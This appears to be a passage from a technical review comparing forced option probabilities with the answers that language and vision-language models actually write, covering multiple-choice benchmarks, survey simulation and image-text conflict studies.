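| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement between the two measures. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies are less than a percentage point apart, but the measures give different answers on about one question in seven. If the written answers were spread evenly over the four letters, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be about 0.86 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 0.31 for Llama 2 7B.

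On the opinion questions, the mismatch for the Llama 2 models fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the time on these ordinary poll questions. The forced measure included a "Refused" option, but a model that declines in a full sentence may put little probability on that option's letter. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, while the first-token method still returned a choice each time.

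Excluding refusals still left a considerable mismatch. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. But when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction without a sample. Its written answers stayed much more evenly spread, so the sample apparently changed the letter scores far more than the replies.

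The same group's *Look at the Text* added Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch of 56.8% on MMLU. It also had the largest accuracy gap, with 50.8% for its written answers and 30.2% for its first-token choices. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the researchers also read the letters at its third token. They did the same at the second token for the Llama 2 models, which began with a space token. The scores became slightly more stable but remained less stable than the written answers.

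One study measured stability by adding typos to the questions or swapping words, then computing the entropy of the answers across versions, which is 0 if the answer never changes. To limit the effect of option order, it took a majority vote over five orders for each version. With letter typos, entropy was 0.60 for Gemma's first-token choices and 0.40 for its written answers, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually begins its answer with the option letter. The first-token choice was therefore less stable than the written answer in Gemma, where the two often disagreed, and about equally stable in Mistral, where they mostly agreed. This is consistent with the letters being ranked at a position where Gemma was about to write something else.

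These results show that the two measures can disagree on a majority of ordinary questions. The rate may not apply to forced scoring in general, because the studies scored the letters without an answer stem and didn't check how much total probability the options received. Cappelletti and colleagues' later results with stems suggest that scoring at a better position would have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

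### When the prompt asks for one symbol

Agreement can be very high when the model writes the scored symbol immediately. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images. The prompts asked for a single capital letter, and the models decoded greedily. The letter in the reply matched the option with the highest probability in 518,644 of 536,781 replies, or 96.6%.

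This is by far the largest item-level comparison here, but its setup makes agreement likely. The researchers read the probabilities at whichever decoding step each model's implementation used, which wasn't always the first token. If the model writes a letter at that step, greedy decoding picks the most probable letter by definition. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, compares the generated letter with the letter probabilities only at temperatures above 0, because at 0 the two would always give the same answer.

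The two measures disagreed on 3.4% of the records, or 18,137 in total. Replies that hit the length limit can explain few of these mismatches, since there were only 429 such replies. Most runs also used a small penalty on repeated tokens, which can change the greedy choice, and the text parser sometimes took the last standalone letter in a reply as the answer. Zhao and colleagues don't say how much each of these contributed. The records overlap heavily because the same questions recur at up to seven image sizes, so the large count makes the average precise for these four benchmarks but doesn't make it apply more widely.

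On a rating scale, a researcher may want the whole distribution of forced scores and not just the top answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight chat models rate four states, such as how happy or how interested they were, from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations. They read each of the 32,000 answers in three ways: as the most probable digit, as the digit in a reply sampled at temperature 0.8, and as the expected digit (the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities).

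The prompt asked for just a number, and only 6 sampled replies contained no digit. Digits had 99.9% of the first-token probability on average and never less than 72%. The four problems that can make the two measures disagree were therefore mostly absent, except for the decision rule.

Always taking the most probable digit made the ratings look more uniform than the ones the models would write. Martorell and Bianchi computed the entropy of each kind of rating over the 1,000 answers for each model and state. Averaged over the models, it was between 0.53 and 1.06 bits for the most probable digit, depending on the state, and between 0.87 and 1.69 bits for the sampled digit. The expected digit's entropy was close to the sampled digit's, at 0.85 to 1.54 bits.

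The two measures can have similar spread but give different answers on the same item, and Martorell and Bianchi don't report an item-level agreement rate. The expected digit may also be one the model never writes. For example, a model that writes "3" half the time and "7" half the time has an expected digit of 5.

The expected digit correlated best with the researchers' probes, which estimate the rated state from the model's activations. For happiness, the correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for the sampled one. This makes sense because the expected digit includes information about the less probable digits and has no sampling noise. The higher correlation is a good reason to prefer the forced reading for studying a model's internals, but it doesn't show which number a user would see.

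### When the reply is freer

Agreement is harder to maintain when the answer format varies. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used ten open models to simulate 32 million answers to political surveys. It presented the options as full text or with letters or numbers, in the original or reverse order, and measured how consistently each method answered across the four versions. The figures below are averages of Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of answers.

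| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Generated choice, valid options only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Open reply, classified afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

These figures show how often each method agrees with itself when the format changes, which limits how often the two methods can agree with each other. The largest models' open replies usually stayed the same across formats, but their first-token choices often changed, so the two can't match closely in all four formats.

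For the third row, the researchers restricted the model's output to a short structured record that could contain only a valid option. Under greedy decoding, this is close to taking a forced score after the opening of the record, and the resulting choices were nearly as consistent as the open replies. The format around the answer may therefore matter more than whether the researcher reads a probability or a generated word. However, an answer stem in ordinary prose helped very little, so moving the scored position isn't always enough.

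Reasoning lowers agreement further. In the forecasting study described earlier, Sarfati and colleagues compared their model's answer when forced to commit at once with the most common answer in its free replies. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, 64% of a set labelled late 2025, and 56% of a set labelled early 2026. Using the most common answer removes much of the sampling noise, and few of the matches can be due to luck because open-ended forecasts have many possible answers.

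Sarfati and colleagues nonetheless call the forced answer a "near-exact proxy" for the model's committed answer and confidence. That seems generous for a measure that gives a different answer on a third of the questions. The description fits accuracy better, because in a sample of questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer on only 4% and to the same wrong answer on 72%.

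Removing the options from the prompt changes the question. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ranked seven vision-language models by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images, then ranked them again without the options, using another model to grade the open answers. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, two tests of fine visual detail, and 0.09 on A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about images. Without ties, a tau of 0.09 means that about 55% of the pairs kept their order, close to the 50% expected by chance.

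The models generated both sets of answers, so this isn't a comparison of forced and free answers, and a correlation between rankings doesn't measure agreement on individual items. It does isolate one part of the gap, the effect of listing the options. A letter score may match the letter the model would write but still poorly predict what it says when the options aren't listed. Rosenthal and colleagues also gave each model its own open answer before it chose from the list. This raised accuracy for most models but didn't consistently restore the ranking from the open questions.

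### Knowledge and behaviour

Many researchers use forced scores to study what a model has learned rather than to predict its replies, and they see generation as an extra obstacle. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), for example, tests 41 open models on 192 passages about where an object is and where a character thinks it is. It compares the log-probabilities of two location words, such as "box" and "basket".

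Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, develop the argument with a concept from child psychology. A young child may fail a test because the instructions are confusing or speaking is hard, even if they have the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank call these extra difficulties task demands. Choosing between given answers is less demanding than producing one, so they expect models, especially weaker ones, to show abilities when choosing that they don't show when producing answers.

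They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed a pattern of digits, either by writing the next entry or by assigning probabilities to listed entries, which were then compared. In another, they answered trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair costs $10 more and the two cost $13 together. The teacher-forced version compared the probabilities of the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. Two other tasks compared direct probabilities with the models' answers to explicit questions about the next word and about grammar.

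Hu and Frank measured the gap between forced choice and production in log-odds, log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), except in the next-word task, where they used log-probability. An accuracy of 60% with forced choice and 20% with production would give a gap of 1.79, while 80% and 70% would give 0.54. The gap shrank with model size in all four tasks, and the trend was statistically significant in all of them except the trick questions. It also shrank during training in the two tasks they followed in one model, OLMo 7B.

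Guessing could explain part of the shrinking gap between production and choice. A model that guesses at random will choose correctly between two answers half the time but will almost never produce the right one, so guessing alone would give weak models a large gap. This doesn't apply to the next-word task, where both methods measure the log-probability of the same word, and the gap shrank there too. The evidence for an effect of task demands is therefore reasonably good, but stronger for some contrasts than for others.

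*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) found a similar advantage for direct scores. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on pairs of sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of pairs. When asked explicitly about plausibility, two of the models, Falcon and MPT, performed at chance with every prompt.

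Mistral was an exception. On sentence pairs that swapped two people's roles, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, the instruction-tuned version scored 73% by sentence probability and 84% when asked which sentence was more plausible. The base version scored 82% by sentence probability and 63% when asked. Direct scores therefore do not always give better results, even for measuring knowledge.

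Kauf and colleagues compared the probability of a sentence with the probability of an answer about that sentence. For three of their four prompts, they read the answer from the probabilities of fixed responses such as "1" and "2". Their results favour one question over another, but they also don't measure the gap between forced scores and free replies.

The argument from task demands may be right about what a model knows, but it doesn't establish what the model will say. Showing that the correct answer is more probable than a wrong one is enough for a claim about knowledge, but a claim about behaviour requires the answer's probability among all possible replies. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.0002 and the wrong one 0.0001, the model has picked up something about the question, yet it will write the correct answer about twice in 10,000 replies.

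In Hu and Frank's results, for example, the smaller models gave the correct answers to trick questions slightly more probability than the tempting ones, but gave much more to other text. Hu and Frank accept that free generation draws on the same distribution as forced choice, and that comparing the options' probabilities may reveal distinctions that sampling would not.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use forced scores to argue that a model can know the current fact and still prefer an outdated one. They tested four base models on facts that change, such as who runs a company, and looked for cases where the model favoured the former office-holder although it had also learned the newer name. Adding a date to the question switched the preference to the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases, depending on the model. These figures come from comparing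 the averaged scores of the two names, so they don't show how often a model would write either one.

A model can pass their test for knowing a fact and still rarely write the newer name. The name passes if its average log-probability per token is at least −3 after the dated question. A three-token name that only just passes has a total log-probability of −9, so the model would write it about once in 8,100 samples. The threshold may be a sensible minimum for detecting a trace of the fact in the model, but it is far too low to predict that a user will ever see the name.

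*Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model meets the study's definition of perfectly knowing an answer but is unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. The generated replies underestimate the model's knowledge, but a score that credits the model with the answer would mislead users about the replies they are likely to get.

The dispute is therefore partly about what the researcher wants to measure, and more accurate scoring won't resolve it. The appeal to hidden knowledge also works only if the question has a correct answer. When a researcher asks which of two contradictory sources a model follows, neither answer is correct, and it is hard to say that the model follows a source if its preference for that source never appears in its replies.

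## How often they agree when image and text conflict

When an image and a text support different answers, a model's forced choice matches its written choice on about 75% to 82% of the items that researchers could compare. Ghosh and colleagues used arithmetic problems that the model solves in writing, and Barua and colleagues used short questions that the model reasons about before choosing a letter. Both studies excluded many replies before comparing, and neither compared a forced short answer with the same kind of answer written freely.

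### Two arithmetic problems in one prompt

Ghosh and colleagues built their items from the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set and 300 simpler problems from SVAMP. They turned each problem into an image and paired it with the text of the next problem on the list. In one pair, the answer to the image's problem is 18 and the answer to the text's problem is 3, so the model's answer shows which problem it solved. The prompt calls the inputs Source A and Source B and swaps the labels on every other item, so that neither input looks like the main one.

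They then made one source harder to read while leaving the other clean. They blurred images at three levels, adding pixel noise at the two stronger ones. In texts, they deleted or replaced a random 8%, 18% or 35% of the characters. Including the clean version, each pair appears in seven conditions.

Six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote worked solutions under greedy decoding. The researchers read the forced score right after the delimiter that introduces the answer, without a worked solution before it. The sign of the averaged margin matched the written choice on 20,281 of 26,893 observations, or 75.4% (95% interval 74.4% to 76.4%). The table gives each model's rate and the share of its trials that entered the comparison. Both halves of the table include the clean condition.

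| Model | Agreement, image degraded | Agreement, text degraded | Share compared, image degraded | Share compared, text degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 86.1% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.2% | 75.1% | 62.5% | 43.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.3% | 74.6% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 78.1% | 72.7% | 36.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 72.6% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
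| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 61.2% |

Excluding 19 pairs whose two problems have the same answer leaves 1,600 pairs. With seven conditions and six models, that makes 67,200 trials, and the 26,893 observations are 40.0% of them. In the other 60%, the reply matched neither answer or both, the reply contained no valid answer, or the margin was missing or exactly zero. The decidable share may therefore be slightly above 40%. The model wrote the answer that the forced score had picked in 30.2% of all trials.

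Many of the excluded replies probably contain ordinary mistakes. If a model works on the problem in the text but makes a multiplication error, it has followed the text, but its answer matches neither source. The comparison is therefore weighted toward problems the model can solve, and the margin may well be a worse guide to what the model chooses on harder ones.

The published totals also allow a breakdown by condition. The clean condition appears in both halves of the table, so the halves add up to 31,400 observations instead of 26,893. The difference of 4,507 is the number of clean observations. The same subtraction gives the number of matches in the clean condition.

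| Condition | Trials | Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources clean | 9,600 | 4,507 (46.9%) | 76.8% |
| Image degraded | 28,800 | 13,794 (47.9%) | 79.2% |
| Text degraded | 28,800 | 8,592 (29.8%) | 68.6% |

Corrupting the text lowered both the number of usable replies and how often those replies matched the option probabilities. Agreement may have fallen because several of the models already favoured the text when both sources were clean. Blurring the image would push their margins further from zero, while corrupting the text would move them closer to zero, where a small disturbance can change the sign. Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't fit this explanation, since its replies matched its probabilities more often when the text was corrupted.

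A likely cause of the 6,612 mismatches is that the forced score leaves out the working. A written solution probably commits the model to one of the two problems within a sentence or two, and the rest builds on that choice. The forced score instead requires a small model to give the result of a multi-step calculation in one go, so it is a little surprising that the agreement is as high as it is. Averaging over tokens will also have changed some signs, since an answer such as 18 can take more tokens than an answer such as 3. Random sampling caused none of the mismatches, because the models decoded greedily.

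Ghosh and colleagues call the two measures moderately consistent and use the margin as their main measure. Their published counts don't separate text choices from image choices, so readers can't calculate kappa from them.

### A contrast that reverses between arithmetic and charts

The study's main question is whether a model moves away from a damaged text as readily as from a damaged image. For each item, with m the margin in favour of the text answer,

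R_I = m(image heavily degraded) − m(clean)

R_T = m(clean) − m(text heavily degraded)

A = R_T − R_I

Suppose an item's margin is 1.0 when both sources are clean, 1.5 when the image is degraded and −1.0 when the text is degraded. Then R_I is 0.5, R_T is 2.0 and A is 1.5, so degrading the text changes the margin more than degrading the image does.

Ghosh and colleagues also made 229 items that each pair a chart with a short report giving a different value for the same quantity. In one, the chart gives California's 2019 poverty rate as 11.8 and the report gives 14.8. For each model, the table shows the median A under forced scoring and, for the charts, the equivalent contrast in generated answers, which is a difference between proportions.

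| Model | GSM8K, forced | SVAMP, forced | Charts, forced | Charts, generated (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | +3.877 | +6.000 | −2.175 | −0.475 (162) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.950 | +3.524 | −1.156 | −0.882 (93) |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.310 | +3.548 | −0.963 | too few |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.616 | +1.234 | −0.280 | −0.630 (73) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.107 | +1.385 | −1.221 | −0.876 (113) |
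| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.059 | −0.731 | −1.362 | −0.920 (188) |

Five of the six models reacted more strongly to damaged text on the arithmetic items, but all six reacted more strongly to the damaged image on the charts. This reversal remained after adjusting for how much each kind of damage lowers accuracy when the model sees only that source, and when plain images of tables replaced the charts. Prompt wording affected the size of the contrast more than its direction. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's contrast fell from +0.813 to +0.060 when a neutral prompt replaced one that presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment.

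To check that length correction hadn't produced the result, they recomputed the margin as

m_α = S_T / n_T^α − S_V / n_V^α

where S is a candidate's summed score and n its number of tokens. An α of 0 gives the plain sum and an α of 1 gives the average. The contrast kept its sign at 0, 0.5 and 1 in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and it was statistically significant every time. Its size changed a good deal. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's contrast on GSM8K, for example, was 4.97 with sums and 1.95 with averages.

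This check is convincing for the contrast but provides little evidence about single items. R_I and R_T each compare an item with itself, so a fixed advantage for the longer answer cancels out, but that advantage can still change the sign of a single margin, on which the 75.4% depends. The reported agreement uses only averaged scores, so it is unknown whether summed scores would have matched the written answers more often.

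There is no item-by-item agreement rate for the charts, although the two measurements are much closer in form there. The chart prompt asks for a single line with the delimiter and the answer, which is where the forced score is read. The only available comparison is between the last two columns of the table. They agree in direction for every model with enough usable replies, but they rank the models differently. Idefics3-8B has the largest forced contrast and the smallest generated one. The sizes of the forced contrasts may not be comparable across models, because they are measured in log-probability per token and the models split numbers into tokens differently.

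Forced scores can make a result look more complete than the generated answers support. Phi-3.5-Vision gave a decidable answer in all the required conditions on only nine chart items, but its forced contrast covers all 229. InternVL2-8B has no forced score because its chat interface doesn't support scoring a supplied answer. Its generated answers gave a contrast of +0.391 on 105 items, the opposite direction to the other six models' forced contrasts. The claim that all models reverse on charts therefore holds only for the six with forced scores, not for all seven open models in the study.

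### Predicting the combined margin from each source alone

Barua and colleagues ask how a model weighs the two sources. They score the same two candidates in four contexts: with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. Let π be the margin from the question alone, and let e_T and e_V be the amounts by which the passage and the image each move it. Their model predicts the margin with both sources present as

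s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

This approach borrows from research on human perception, where people who see and hear conflicting things tend to weight each sense by its reliability. If a language model combined independent evidence from image and text according to Bayes' rule, both weights would be 1. Here the weights are free parameters, with one pair for each model and dataset.

They fitted the weights on items with at most one degraded source and tested them on new items with both degraded. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variance in the combined margins for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule in which the model follows whichever source gives the larger margin explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. Adding an interaction between the sources raised the variance explained by at most 0.1 points. The weights also worked almost as well on other kinds of damage, such as blacked-out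 pixels and vaguer passages.

The fitted weights separate how strong the evidence is from how heavily the model weights it. For Qwen3.5-4B on real-world scenes, the passage moved the average margin by 4.77 and the image by −1.65, with weights of 0.477 and 0.707 and an average π of −0.10. The prediction is

0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 − 0.10 = 1.0

The model gives the image more weight but still favours the text answer, because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to interpret the image. Barua and colleagues argue that earlier reports of "blind faith in text" may largely reflect this difference in how directly the two sources give an answer.

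Some items may not be conflicts for the model. With the image alone, Gemma3-4B favoured the intended image answer on only 69% of the real-world scenes. Every model favoured the text answer on at least 92% of the items in each dataset when given the passage alone.

These analyses all predict forced scores from other forced scores. A good fit shows that the margins follow a consistent rule, but a separate check is needed to tell whether written answers follow the same rule.

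### Agreement by size of margin

For the check, Barua and colleagues took 100 examples from each of their three datasets and used all 36 combinations of image blur and text noise. Each model received the image, the passage, the question and the two answers as lettered options. It could reason for up to 512 tokens and had to end with a letter. The researchers ran each case twice, swapping the letters the second time, for a total of 10,800 pairs per model. They kept only the pairs in which the model chose the same answer both times.

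The table compares those choices with the sign of the margin, overall and for each third of the pairs by size of margin.

| Model | Pairs kept | Agreement | Smallest margins | Middle | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9% | 81.3% | 67.1% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.6% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 76.7% | 79.5% | 63.7% | 83.4% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 78.1% | 75.3% | 62.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

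Including the omitted pairs would lower these rates by a predictable amount. If a model picks the letter A both times, its answer changes when the letters swap, so the forced choice matches only one of the two replies. If those pairs count as 50% agreement, agreement over all replies would be between 70% and 75%, assuming that every reply contained a readable letter. The filter is reasonable for studying preferences between answers, but less suitable for estimating how often a forced score predicts a reply, because a user who sees the options once gets the unstable replies too.

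Pooling over the whole grid probably has the opposite effect. Only one of the 36 combinations leaves both the image and the text clean. In 11 others, every word of the passage is random or the blur is at its maximum, so little conflict remains. Barua and colleagues don't report a separate agreement rate for clean items.

Agreement rises with the size of the margin, which is the most useful result here because it lets a researcher judge which items to trust. A margin in the smallest third predicts the answer only somewhat better than a coin toss. For three of the models, a margin in the largest third predicts it correctly more than nine times in ten. But a large margin doesn't guarantee agreement. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, agreement hardly rises from the middle third to the largest. If its mismatches came only from near ties, they should have become rarer, so the listed options or the written reasoning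 must sometimes overturn a strong teacher-forced preference.

### Why many margins are small

An ordinary question usually has one answer that the evidence supports, and the margin between it and a wrong answer can be large. On a conflict item, each answer has a source behind it, and the two contributions partly cancel. Qwen3.5-4B's results on document scans show this clearly. With the passage alone, its average margin was 4.5 in favour of the text answer, and with the image alone it was 2.9 in favour of the image answer. For both together, the fitted rule predicts

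0.542 × 4.36 − 0.820 × 3.03 + 0.17 = 0.05

An average near zero doesn't prove that most of the individual margins were small, because large margins in opposite directions could also cancel out. But it shows how two fairly confident readings can combine to give almost no preference.

Small margins matter even under greedy decoding, because the text a model writes before its answer can shift the odds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose this text adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the margin m. The probability that the margin keeps its sign is then Φ(|m|/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

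| Size of forced margin | Chance that the sign survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

The same disturbance could cause most of the disagreement on conflict items in both studies, even if the scoring has no faults, but it would cause almost none on easy questions with margins above 4. Gradual degradation adds to the problem because a preference that moves from one source to the other has to pass through zero.

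This simple account assumes that the reasoning a model writes before answering shifts the margin toward each source equally often. If the reasoning tends to favour one source, for example because the model restates the passage before it discusses the image, large margins will also mispredict some answers, mostly when they favour the other source. An agreement percentage doesn't show whether the errors are balanced or one-sided.

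### Replies that start with the answer

Agreement is higher when the model gives its answer at the same position where the score is read. *Believing Is Seeing* studies images that contradict what the model expects, rather than a text passage. In one example, the image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a statement whose expected ending is "parrot". On three LLaVA models, the forced decision matched the freely written completion in 87% to 95% of conflicts.

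In most of its items, the answer is the next few words of the statement, which leaves little room for other text before it. The scoring is also more forgiving, because each side has several accepted strings and the best one counts. The models chose the image answer on about 74% of one major set of items. If the written completions gave that answer equally often, kappa would be between roughly 0.66 and 0.87, so lopsided choices alone don't explain the high agreement.

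The table sets out the three designs.

| | Arithmetic pairs | Passage against image | Image against expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer scored | number, averaged over tokens | word or short phrase, averaged over tokens | best of several strings, summed |
| Where the score is read | after the delimiter, with no working | start of the reply, or after a stem for Gemma3 | directly after the statement or question |
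| What the model writes | worked solution and a number | reasoning, then one of two letters | short completion |
| Left out | replies matching neither answer or both | pairs whose answer changed with the letters | items where the model didn't expect the other answer |
| Agreement | 75.4% | 75.3% to 82.0% | 87% to 95% |

The pattern is consistent with written reasoning causing much of the disagreement, but the comparison is not controlled, since the models, questions and exclusions all differ. A controlled test would use one model and one set of conflict items, and vary only whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ghosh and colleagues' chart items, with their answer-only prompt, would be a good place to start.

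The same design choice makes agreement almost automatic when taken to the extreme, as with the single-letter prompts described earlier. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test 11 models on items where the image, the text and common knowledge each support a different answer. The prompt allows only a single letter, and the models decode at temperature 0. The researchers take the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at the position where the model writes its letter, and convert them into shares for the three sources. They report that the written letters and the shares rank the models very similarly.

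That consistency can't rule out a bias that affects both measures. In the conflict items, the image answer and the text answer swap between options B and C, but the common-knowledge answer is always option A. A habit of answering "A" would therefore raise the apparent influence of prior knowledge in both the written letters and the probabilities. In the study, prior knowledge misleads every model more often than the text does (18.2% to 52.1% of items, against 1.8% to 39.6%), and a preference for "A" could account for some of that difference.

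### Models that give no forced scores

Researchers usually can't compare option probabilities with generated answers for the strongest models. Ghosh and colleagues had only generated answers from GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, because neither interface could score a supplied answer. On the charts, both models' contrasts were in the same direction as those of the open models, with 95% intervals of −0.971 to −0.873 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.854 to −0.684 for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

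Both models mostly followed the chart while it was legible. When it was lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of its decidable replies and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. Both followed the report much more often when the blur was stronger. Damaging the report made little difference because they weren't relying on it much.

GPT-5.6-Luna was also tested on 300 of the GSM8K conflicts, where it reacted more strongly to damaged text, with a contrast of +0.291 (interval 0.169 to 0.407) on the 189 items with usable replies throughout. Two runs on identical clean items gave text-following rates of 65.9% and 60.2%. The direction of the contrast was the same with either run as the baseline, but the gap of nearly six points shows that a hosted model's written answers can vary between identical runs. These results support the claim about charts and arithmetic, but they can't show whether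 a margin would have predicted the models' replies.

*SAGE* (2026), which tests how well models match images to word senses, also could not get token probabilities for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 with the settings it used, and could get them for at most 20 candidate tokens with the older GPT-4.1-mini. It asked these models for a rating from 0 to 100 instead. Asking for ratings can change the results. The open model Gemma3-12B performed much worse when it gave ratings than when the researchers read its probabilities for YES and NO.

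A list of 20 tokens also gives less information than a forced score. It covers only the positions that the model reaches while writing, so a researcher can't see the probabilities of later tokens in an answer that the model didn't choose. If a candidate's first token isn't among the 20, the list gives no probability for that candidate.

*Believing Is Seeing* got such a list from Gemini 4 Argon but no usable log-odds from GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. To estimate how strongly these models expected the usual answer, it borrowed the average margin of its open models. For Gemini 4 Argon, the estimated effect of prior expectations was 0.11 with the borrowed margins and −0.05 with the model's own. Both intervals included zero, so neither estimate is firm, but the change of sign gives little reason to trust borrowed margins.

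The agreement rates for conflicts between image and text therefore come entirely from small open models. Applying them to frontier models would be a guess, and would probably overstate agreement where those models reason before they answer. The researchers could not switch off thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example.

### Replies the tests leave out

When a chart and a report disagree, a user might most want the model to say so, but neither agreement test lets the model give that as its final answer. Ghosh and colleagues tell the model in the chart prompt that the sources conflict, then ask for one line containing only the answer. They state that they don't test whether models notice the contradiction, express uncertainty or decline to answer. In Barua and colleagues' check, the model can discuss the conflict in its reasoning but must end with one of two letters.

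The check also can't show how often an open question would produce a third answer, or a compromise such as "grayish blue", because listing the two candidates as options makes the model unlikely to write anything else. The arithmetic test allows other answers, but drops them all without separating wrong calculations from any replies that point out the conflict.

The generated replies in *Believing Is Seeing* give some idea of how often models choose an answer outside the candidates. The paper asked the three frontier models to complete each statement with the single most fitting word. Without the image, 126 to 141 of 473 replies per model matched neither the expected answers nor the image's answers. With a clean image, 10% to 12% still matched neither, counting only items where the model had given the expected answer without the image. The statements were written to have two likely endings.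 An open question about two contradictory sources leaves much more room for an answer that no candidate covers.

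## From single answers to deference rates

Studies of conflict items usually report a deference rate, the share of items on which a model follows a given source. Errors on single items can cancel out or shift the rate in one direction, so the percentage of items on which forced and written answers agree doesn't show how far apart the two deference rates are. Researchers also compute deference rates in three ways, which can give different numbers even when the forced scores describe the model's replies perfectly.

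### Three kinds of deference rate

Take n conflict items, and let mᵢ be the preference margin for the text answer on item i. The rate of deference to the text can be any of these:

sign rate = (number of items with mᵢ > 0) / n

probability rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1 / (1 + e^(−mᵢ))

generated rate = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The sign rate treats a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 10 the same. The probability rate counts the first as 0.52 of a text answer and the second as almost 1. The generated rate covers only the items with a decidable answer, so its denominator can be much smaller than n.

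If a model always replies immediately with one of two single-token candidates, the sign rate equals the generated rate under greedy decoding, and the probability rate equals the expected generated rate under sampling at temperature 1. The sign rate and the probability rate can still differ widely. Suppose the text answer has a probability of 0.6 on 80 of 100 items and 0.05 on the other 20. The sign rate is 80%, which looks like strong deference to the text, but the probability rate is 49%.

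A few extreme items can dominate the average margin, so it is not a deference rate. With 90 margins of −0.5 and 10 margins of +10, the average is +0.55 in favour of the text, although the text answer is ahead on only 10% of items. *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also shows the difference between an average shift and a share. It edited the signs in photographs to indicate a false location and asked 20 models for coordinates. Compared with the same scenes without the text, the false signs moved every model's guesses closer to the false location on average, but only 6.5% to 20.1% of the guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of it.

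Lu and colleagues report both a share of written answers and an average probability for their 11 models. Their prompts ask for only a letter and they use greedy decoding, so the share of written answers is close to a sign rate. The table leaves out the common-knowledge answers.

| Model | Image, written | Image, probability | Text, written | Text, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
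| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 66.3% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 55.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.9% | 41.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 33.4% | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 18.8% | 39.6% | 38.5% |

The gaps are small, averaging 1.9 percentage points for the text answer across all 11 models. They matter more for answers that a model rarely writes. With the common-knowledge answers set aside, Qwen3.8-27B follows the text over the image 2.5% of the time when measured by the letters it writes and 8.2% when measured by its probabilities. The order of two models also depends on the measure. Qwen3-VL-8B writes the text answer more often than LLaVA-OneVision-7B but gives it slightly less probability on average.

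With replies this short, most of the difference must come from counting top answers in one column and averaging probabilities in the other. Longer replies would add the other sources of disagreement.

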